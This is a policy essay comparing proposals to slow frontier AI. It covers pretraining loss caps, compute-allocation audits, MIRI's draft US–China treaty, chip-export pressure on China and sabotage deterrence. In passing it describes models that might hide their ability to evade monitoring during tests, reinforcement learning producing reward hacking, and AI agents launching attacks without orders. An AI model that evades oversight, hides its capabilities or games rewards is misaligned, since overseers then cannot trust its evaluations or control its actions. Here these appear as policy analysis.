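Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs while companies were turning to other methods. In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again. A rule that covers one stage of training can therefore become weaker or stricter without anyone changing it, depending on where developers find their next gains.

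In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss, using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the result applies to closed models, a cap on loss would leave progress at about 52% of its usual speed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a cap could achieve, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

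### How to score badly on purpose

Kaplan also objects that a company can change a model's loss through the way it trains and measures the model. Developers usually exaggerate what their models can do, but under a loss limit they would want to understate it, because a model that seems worse at predicting text would be allowed to improve further.

The simplest differences arise without any dishonesty, because the loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 76. If the company splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.76, and if another company's system splits it into 130, the same total gives 0.58. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models closer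 to any limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but OpenAI and Anthropic also use different test data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once. To catch subtler versions, they might have to read the company's pretraining code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability appeared.

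Some cases would remain unclear even if auditors had full access. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, and have good technical reasons for doing so. The model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction could then understate its ability, and an auditor might be unable to tell whether the company intended this.

### A push towards riskier training

Kaplan's last objection to a limit on loss is that developers who could not improve pretraining would expand reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict. The Rupture Brief quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to obtain the reward in ways its developers did not intend.

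The objection is plausible but depends on how quickly companies would expand reinforcement learning without a limit. They already have strong commercial reasons to expand it, and a limit adds to the danger only if it leads them to do more of this training than they would have done anyway. Kaplan's figures show that reinforcement learning produces large gains, but they do not measure how much riskier those gains are than equal gains from other stages of training.

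Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the delay to look for better ways to pretrain. Larsen and colleagues call the unused improvements an overhang. If a company abandoned the limit after a year, it could apply all that year's new methods at once and soon return close to its earlier course. A rival that stole those methods could use them without waiting.

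They still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Delaying a capability gives researchers more time even if progress is faster afterwards, and a basic standard could improve as auditors found ways around it. They worry less than Kaplan about comparing companies, because they think a third party could easily assemble a common test set. Their greater concern is that current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the cap.

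### What Anthropic would measure

Kaplan prefers using several measures rather than one. oaoage lists them as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and Kaplan's post supports outside checks by embedded evaluators.

These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent, and they capture gains from reinforcement learning. But they are harder to turn into a rule. A model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide this ability during a test, and the effect of AI on research speed is hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic.

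Anthropic had already published a different set of figures about itself on 17 September, five days after Amodei called for pacing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the first measure is meant to reveal a shift from AI collaborating with researchers to AI leading them, for instance by choosing the direction of research.

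The measurements set no limit. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them and expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate a slowdown. It describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The AI Futures Project builds on the same idea, but would have every leading company use common categories, submit to an audit and eventually accept a cap.

### Following the chip-hours

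Larsen and Dean call their system Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Each company would record every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and regularly publish the totals. Their illustration, with rounded figures, shows a company before and after it moves compute away from research on capabilities:

| Use of compute | What it includes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Experiments on algorithms and data, and training more capable models | 64% | 19% |
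| Serving customers | Answering requests from outside users | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards | Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | Work with minimal effect on capabilities, including some safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and equipment not yet in use | 7% | 7% |

Each job's record would include the chip type, the hours used and details that depend on the kind of work, such as the user, model and data. The company would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-hours. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Customer conversations that the company later trains on would count towards capabilities.

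An independent auditor would have to confirm that the records cover all the company's chips, including rented ones, and that the labels are correct. The total is easier to verify than the labels, because compute accounting and monitoring hardware could provide the evidence, including on whether supposedly idle chips are running.

Deciding which work counts as capabilities research requires judgement. Larsen and Dean would include any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This definition makes it harder to present a capabilities project as safety work. But much safety research teaches models to follow instructions more reliably, which also makes them more useful, so the definition could place valuable safety work under the cap. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that there are many edge cases, and care less about the exact definition than about preventing large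 capability gains from exempt work.

Mislabelling a small share of the work can hide a lot of computing. A company with a million H100s has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it labels 5% of them as safety work but uses them for capabilities, it hides 36 million chip-hours. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, that is about 5×10^25 FLOP, or half of California's threshold, every month. Random checks would probably find some of the mislabelled jobs, but the auditor would also have to recognise that the labels were false.

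### What a 15% cap would do

The second part of the proposal would cap the share of compute that goes into capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. The group expects that the waiting period Amodei proposed writing into law would delay it by only about two months.

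The estimate assumes an early start and a strict cap. It also depends on all the leading companies complying, because one that kept its old research budget could continue on its old course. Its authors say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting agreement.

A simple calculation suggests why the delay is limited. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, but the amount allowed under the cap grows with the company's total compute. If that total grows sixfold a year, as Anthropic's spending and falling chip prices suggest, 15% of it would match the original research compute after about ten months. This is only a rough check on the estimate, because the company would still do less research than it would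 have without the cap, and slower research would also delay better algorithms.

A company could also raise its research allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. To keep doing its original amount of research under a 15% cap, it would need more than four times its original compute. Few companies could expand that much quickly, but the rule would reward expansion. A treaty could avoid this by capping the number of H100-hours spent on capabilities research and lowering that number over time.

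The cap also creates an overhang, because the chips would still exist. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a company could move them back to research and produce a sudden jump in progress. A government that suspected a rival of preparing to do this might act first.

### Could a rival state check either limit?

To enforce a limit on loss, a foreign inspector would need to test the pretrained model. The company could load the model into a neutral data centre, where agreed software would measure its loss on text kept secret from the company. Otherwise, the company could train the model to do badly on that text. The test would take little computing and reveal only the loss. But to rule out the possibility that the company had deliberately weakened the model, inspectors might have to examine the pretraining code and data, which are among the secrets a company most wants to keep from a rival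 country.

A loss limit is easier to check for open-weight models. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 of them without a company's help, and left out DeepSeek V4 Pro only because it did not fit on the available machine. Any government could do the same when a developer publishes the pretrained base model. But a loss limit would not capture much of what distillation achieves after pretraining, because the loss of the original base model stays the same.

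To enforce a research cap, inspectors would need a continuing record of how a company uses all its chips. They could verify the total without reading any code, but to check how the company had labelled its jobs, they would have to learn what the research was for. An agreed AI classifier in a neutral data centre might sort the jobs and report only each category's share of chip use. Both countries would then have to trust the classifier, and engineers would have reason to describe their jobs in whatever terms it accepted.

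A percentage cap also suits companies better than states. A military laboratory has no customers, and it may classify work as safety research that its rival regards as weapons work. Two governments would need to agree on total amounts of research as well as percentages, and to count state projects toward both.

### Small developers and better algorithms

In September 2026, Magic, a small developer, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretrained model with about a fiftieth of the operations, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. It then trained a second model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, that predicted text better than any open pretrained model available.

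Magic compares the first run to half of GPT-3's pretraining, or about 1.6×10^23 FLOP. That puts the second run at about 1.6×10^24 FLOP. Both are far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A thousand H100s could complete the second run in about a month and a half, in a building that uses roughly as much power as a hospital.

A limit on how low a model's loss may go would apply to a developer with a thousand chips as much as to OpenAI, and would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient. That is its main advantage over a FLOP threshold. But inspectors would still have to find the smaller developer before they could test its model.

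The research cap would be less effective for small developers. A start-up without customers may need to spend nearly all its compute on research, so a 15% cap would force it to close or to buy chips it could not use. Exempting small companies would avoid this but would leave developers like Magic uncapped. A limit set in H100-hours rather than as a percentage would be fairer, since a small company could use its whole allowance for research, but even that modest amount of compute might be enough to match an older frontier model.

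Unlike a loss limit, the research cap would leave researchers at the largest companies with less compute for the experiments they use to find better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would like a loss limit much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. Adding a research cap would partly restrict that build-up and would also cover reinforcement learning, but auditors would have to see far more of each company's work.

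## A draft treaty written for falling compute

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 limits the FLOP used in a training run, but such a limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. To keep the limit useful, the draft sets it low at first, lets officials revise it quickly, and restricts research that makes training more efficient.

### Two governments and a technical body

Any state could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would run it, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, monitor their use and define which research is off limits. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, would not have to sign. It could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material.

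The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Any training | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |

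A developer in the monitored band would have to give the technical body's staff access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running fast, low-precision arithmetic would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone who stayed just under the chip limit could therefore do small experiments unobserved but would struggle to complete a banned run.

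### How long the low starting line lasts

When MIRI chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, some open models had already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5×10^24. MIRI set the threshold low because it doesn't know where the danger begins. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI admits it is gambling that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

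MIRI expected the treaty to take effect in one to two years and left a small margin for better algorithms in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match R1's training after about 15 months. If it falls sixfold a year, that would take about nine months, a period that had already passed by August 2026. Magic's results from September suggest that the faster rate is more accurate, at least for pretraining. Its first run matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretrained model with a sixth of the compute at which MIRI's ban would begin.

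Smaller models also matter, and the limits would still allow most distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay outside monitored facilities. The same chips could train the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 in under four days, using a fifth of the compute at which monitoring begins. But the separate limit on further training would have stopped DeepSeek from turning its V3 model into R1, which took several times 10^23 FLOP by rounded estimates.

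This division makes sense for a treaty against superintelligence. Training a student model mostly spreads abilities its teacher already has, while large reinforcement learning runs can create new ones. The draft does much less to stop a small group from using an existing model to help with a pathogen. Its definitions also do not say whether inspectors should add up the compute from successive runs on one model. Ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP would each need approval, so inspectors would see them, but a developer could argue that none broke the limit.

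### Lowering the line

If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

MIRI values the Council's veto because it prevents a hasty loosening of the rules. But as algorithms improve, an unchanged limit permits more capable models, so a government can loosen the rules in practice by blocking a reduction. If Chinese companies trained more efficiently than American ones, for example, Beijing could let each emergency reduction expire, and Washington could do the same if the advantage were reversed. Reductions that took effect automatically unless both governments voted to stop them would work better as the compute needed to train capable models falls.

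### Restricting the research itself

The draft restricts four kinds of research: methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored facilities, better manufacturing of AI chips, and better chip designs. The technical body would sort this work into Controlled Research, which governments monitor, and Banned Research, which they must prevent. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing such research.

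Research for a specific purpose, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. Finding better prompts for an existing model also stays legal, since this does not alter its parameters. The technical body could also exempt safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits.

The boundary is hard to draw because the same method can serve both permitted and restricted research. A faster way to train a protein model may also work on a language model. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the draft's four authors, acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. MIRI also concedes, in a post on covert projects, that it does not yet have a good working definition of restricted research.

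A similar dispute arose over *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI that would forbid AIs from improving other AIs. ControlAI said the rule covered only "found systems", AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation. A reader pointed out that this definition includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

Chip controls cannot replace research controls. MIRI cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and that a similar share used under 10^22 FLOP in experiments. Researchers could make such discoveries without using a monitored data centre. They would find it harder to prove that a method works at scale, because monitored runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of banned research.

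### Watching the researchers

The draft treaty would therefore have governments monitor people as well as chips. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers near the boundary of restricted work and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

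Whether this is practical depends on how many people are important to AI progress. MIRI estimates that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. In the post on covert projects, MIRI's gut estimate is that algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped.

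That would help, but not for long enough. If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, progress at a third of that rate would still cut it about 1.8-fold a year (the cube root of 6). A hundredfold fall would then take 7.7 years instead of 2.6, but MIRI wants an agreement that could last for decades. Keeping the total fall below tenfold over 20 years would mean limiting the annual fall to about 1.12-fold, or 6% of the recent rate of progress. Research controls would have to stop nearly all improvement, including improvement by people outside the top 500.

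AI systems now make this harder. When MIRI wrote the post, it thought AIs were not yet good enough to drive AI research, but METR has since guessed that AI accounts for most of the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress. The draft lets companies keep running their existing models, so a researcher whom officials never interview could ask one to look for a better training method, and the request might look like ordinary programming.

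MIRI warns in the draft's commentary that monitoring becomes harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement begins, and might become impossible. A version for 2027 would need rules on how people use existing models, which MIRI hoped to avoid because they are more invasive.

### Lawful, and acceptable to whom?

American law has some precedents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private work. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop inventors from publishing or using an invention. Until 1996, arms export rules restricted cryptography.

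None of these settles whether the US government could ban an entire line of civilian research. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In 1999 an appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a license to export encryption code unconstitutionally restrained speech, but the court later withdrew the ruling. Bans on teaching and publishing would be the most open to legal challenge. Limits on the use of large clusters would be easier to defend, because they regulate equipment.

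Universities would have to give up publishing some of their most valued work and change what they teach. MIRI's most encouraging precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But the biologists asked for those limits themselves, and the authorities relaxed most of them within a few years. AI researchers would have to give up much more under an open-ended ban on improving AI. MIRI also suggests paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

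Companies could keep selling the models they already have. MIRI imagines OpenAI as a firm that builds products around existing AI, with American and Chinese auditors in its offices. The firm could still keep a model's knowledge current, but it could not train a stronger successor. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 450 billion more tokens, or 3% of its original training data.

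Chipmakers would lose more. Nvidia could still sell AI chips to approved buyers, but it could not design more efficient ones. Makers of ordinary electronics might suffer too, because some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips. The draft's definition of AI is also very broad, and the intention is to narrow it to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

### Finding seventeen chips

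Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the chip limit by accident, but universities and smaller companies would. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed it, as does a single eight-chip server of Nvidia's newer B200s, which is equivalent to roughly 18 H100s. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

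MIRI accepts that a limit of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and satellites have almost no chance of finding a cluster that small. Domestic authorities would have to rely on mandatory reports, sales records and interviews with technicians. These tools work against a company that hides chips from its government, but they work badly when the government itself is hiding chips from a treaty partner.

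For that case, the draft provides challenge inspections, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But an inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each block one on its own territory. Adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which only a three-quarters vote can stop an inspection, would remove that veto. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors.

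In response to the charge that states would cheat, MIRI concedes in its post on covert projects that some chips would escape monitoring. It guesses that the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, though wear and continued searches should reduce it over time. If 10,000 H100s could all work together, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The ban on large runs would hardly constrain a state with that many hidden chips unless it feared discovery or lacked the researchers and methods to use them well.

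The second part of the reply is that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would spend billions on verification and accept very intrusive checks. That is plausible, but such leaders would have the least reason to cheat. The difficult case is a government that signs under pressure while privately thinking the danger is exaggerated. One reader raised another difficult case, in which a drug cartel buys up chips and recruits researchers. MIRI answered that the chips would still be valuable for legal uses, so there would be no glut of cheap ones, and that few people have the necessary skills.

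### Three other designs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into the hardware, so that chips stop when they have used up a licensed amount of computation. Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through joint US–Chinese regulation. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises the plan's main figures.

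| Proposal | What it limits | Proposed or example limits | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Total compute per run, processing speed of unmonitored clusters, and research | 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | US–Chinese council and a technical body |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Total compute and processing speed | 10^25 FLOP per run; 10^20 FLOP per second per cluster | A body modelled on the nuclear or chemical inspectorates |
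| *A Narrow Path* | Capability | No AIs that improve AIs, break out of their environment, act without bounds or reach superhuman general intelligence | New international institutions |
| Plan A | Capability, supported by chip tracking | A pause at the level of a human genius; 98.5% of chips tracked | Joint US–Chinese regulator |

Al Ramiah and colleagues quote two limits as examples from other proposals, 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster's speed and 10^25 FLOP for total compute, and the two do not fit together well. A cluster running at the speed limit has about 100,000 H100s and could reach the total limit in three days, so many smaller clusters could stay under the speed limit and still exceed the total. Their method for revising the total limit is more useful because it ties each reduction to evidence. They would lower the limit whenever tests showed that a model had reached an earlier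 level of performance with less compute.

Capability limits stay current when training gets cheaper, but MIRI prefers to count FLOP because developers can test a model's capabilities only after building it. Limits on using AI to improve AI would also affect much ordinary development. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) calls that plan's conditions costly and likely to be unpopular.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite view from MIRI and would make most AI research open. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for this in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Inspectors could learn from open research what a hidden project might achieve, but the project could also use the published methods. The plan assumes it will take about ten years before people can build computing capacity that nobody can track. Even 98.5% coverage would leave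 out about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team remains substantially uncertain about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions.

### What the halt would cost

MIRI accepts that its agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and hurt industry. It argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk governments tolerate from nuclear plants. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the risk a halt removes. A long delay to new medicines might be justified if a halt cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, but the same delay would reduce the risk much less if hidden projects kept it at 8%.

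The exemptions would reduce the ban's harm to medical research but not eliminate it. A company could get permission to train a large model for drug discovery, but researchers would have to do without more capable general models, which might help with diseases that no specialised project is studying. These losses would grow the longer the ban lasted, and MIRI's conditions for lifting it include years of success in alignment research.

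A more basic objection is that the treaty concentrates power in two governments. They could amend it for every member, because amendments take effect when the Council agrees. Inspectors from either one could stop a training run in a French hospital or an Indian university. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its larger clusters. MIRI answers that an uncontrolled race would be worse, since it might leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. That supports the treaty if the real alternative is a race, but it doesn't justify giving two governments so much control instead of putting more members on the Council.

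Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A against fears of surveillance by pointing out that an H100 costs $40,000, so ordinary phones and laptops fall outside the rules. The point also applies to MIRI's chip limit, but not to the interviews and employment checks, which target people. MIRI defends those by arguing that without research controls, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments would then have to monitor millions of private machines or give up enforcement. That argument is serious if algorithms keep improving at anything like their recent pace, though it justifies monitoring a small number of specialists better than banning teaching.

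Getting the United States and China to agree may be the hardest problem. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. MIRI's draft could meet some of the same objections in Washington, because the United States would give up its lead and the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments, including what developers report about their training code.

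MIRI proposes to reach the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and steps to build confidence. Governments could start tracking chips and developing monitoring hardware without agreeing on any limit. The stages would take time, though, and the later a 10^24 FLOP limit took effect, the more capable the models it would permit.

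## Responding to a breach: trade limits, chip supply and the threat of force

China has little reason to accept limits like those in MIRI's draft if they would preserve an American lead. In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed that the United States change this by threatening to throttle trade with China unless it agreed to a deal in which both countries slowed frontier AI.

The plan works only if four things are true. China must be unwilling to settle for permanent second place but willing to sign a mutual deal. Trade limits must slow its AI development enough to matter. China must also believe that the United States would impose the limits if China refused the deal, and lift them if it complied.

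### Pressure on a country that fears containment

The claim about second place fits Beijing's behaviour. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes China as trying to do without American chips so that it can become self-reliant. A government willing to go without those chips is unlikely to sign an agreement that ends its chance of catching up.

The same attitude makes China harder to threaten. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. A trade threat would seem to confirm that warning. Thorbecke therefore wants safety talks kept apart from economic competition. That would protect the talks, but China would then lose nothing by refusing a limit.

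### How much would trade limits slow China?

Rhodium Group estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two US policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on chip smuggling, rental and sales.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
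|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027, strict controls double the American advantage from sixfold to twelvefold, but more efficient training would offset much of the increase. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, a country with half as much compute reaches that capability about five months later (ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years). At a threefold rate, the delay is less than eight months. Distillation and growth in China's own chip supply would shorten both delays.

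A delay of several months matters to a government that believes the race is close. But the threat may be strongest around 2027. By 2030, its effect will depend mainly on how many chips China can make, which the US government can influence but not control.

### Believing the threat and the promise

Let K be the net cost to China of accepting the deal, and H the harm that throttling would do. Let q be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that Washington throttles trade if China refuses, and r the chance that it does so even if China signs. Signing is the better choice if

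K < (q − r) × H.

As an example with invented values, suppose K is 3 and H is 10. If q is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the right-hand side is 7, which is more than K, so China signs. If q falls to 0.5 and r rises to 0.3, the right-hand side is 2, which is less than K, so China refuses even though the threatened harm has not changed. When q and r are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so China refuses however large the threatened harm is.

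Retaliation lowers q. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has already withheld critical minerals and magnets from the United States and now depends less on the American market. American companies that sell to China would also lose business. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of a sharp break between the two economies at more than $1 trillion in US sales over a decade. Throttling would cost less, but the companies that would lose sales could afford to lobby against it.

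According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), U.S. chip controls work only if Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan accept that their companies will lose Chinese customers, and Trump's trade policy has made them less willing to do so. Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely not commit to either policy, because it fears retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting.

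### Chip supply as a standing penalty

Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could work without the agreement's members having to make new threats or vote on new punishments each time. In MIRI's draft, only members may own or operate the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence. A country outside the agreement could keep using the chips it had, but it would struggle to replace them or add more, so its loss would grow each year.

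China faces today's American export controls whatever it does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to accept a limit. To use them for enforcement, Washington would have to say what conduct would loosen or tighten them.

The United States has loosened its chip export limits several times, but for other reasons. In 2025 the Trump administration licensed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, which Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls an attempt to return to the rules in place before October 2022. That December the president decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, said the decision directly contradicted his goal of technological pre-eminence. The government lifted the ban in January 2026 and set a 25% charge on sales, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*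 reports that the Commerce Department then cleared sales to ten of China's top technology companies.

Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes this as auctioning access to the highest bidder. If China can get chips by paying a 25% charge, it has little reason to show restraint in exchange for them. China may also not find the offer of chips very attractive. The Washington Times article cites testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that no H200 sales had been completed and that China's own policy was an obstacle.

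Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls again by announcing a rule against this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

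### What the Megaspeed case did to credibility

The bureau enforces export controls, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). The case of Megaspeed helps explain why other departments stepped in. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI computing and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Bessent and others. The department blacklisted the company on 23 November, after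 a scandal over personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive.

The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. *US blacklists Megaspeed* quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation continues.

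If the reports are right, a supplier with a financial interest delayed a penalty that officials already had the power to impose. A foreign government would conclude that American threats depend partly on who is lobbying, which lowers q. Lobbying for tighter controls raises r. Anthropic wants such controls, and Third Way's *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing* opposes giving China advanced chips in exchange for short-term deals. Anthropic and Third Way would both have reasons to resist lifting controls after China signed an agreement.

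Congress could improve both numbers by writing the conditions for tightening and loosening into law, with deadlines for decisions and a public record of company contacts. A later Congress could still change those conditions, but that would take a new law rather than a single phone call.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Trade penalties may come too late if breaking the agreement gives the violator an AI system powerful enough to make them irrelevant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrent, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that would take away the system itself. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

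Some argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could lose control of the system, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and dominate the others. On this view, rivals would disable the project before it finished. A state that expects this has no reason to start, so the threat of sabotage could deter it even without a treaty.

The attacks escalate in steps. Spies learn about the project, then insiders or hackers quietly damage its training runs. If that is not enough, a rival can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, then strike the building with missiles, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect a data centre by building it underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

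They do not expect the standoff to stay stable by itself. They want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

It is hard to say when an attack would be justified. A nuclear test is a single event, but Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum with no single threshold. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not precisely measure the speed of the company's research. A government that planned to attack when a rival's research doubled in speed would be guessing from much worse evidence. The rival might also assume a different threshold, and learn of the disagreement only when its data centre was attacked.

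Attribution is another weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. This unpredictability also invites false accusations. Suppose that rivals ruin 5 of every 100 large runs and that a fifth of the other 95 fail for ordinary reasons. Then 19 of the 24 failures are accidents, and an engineer who blamed sabotage for every failure would be wrong about four times in five. Attacks that AI agents launch without orders, like the one on Hugging Face, make attribution even harder.

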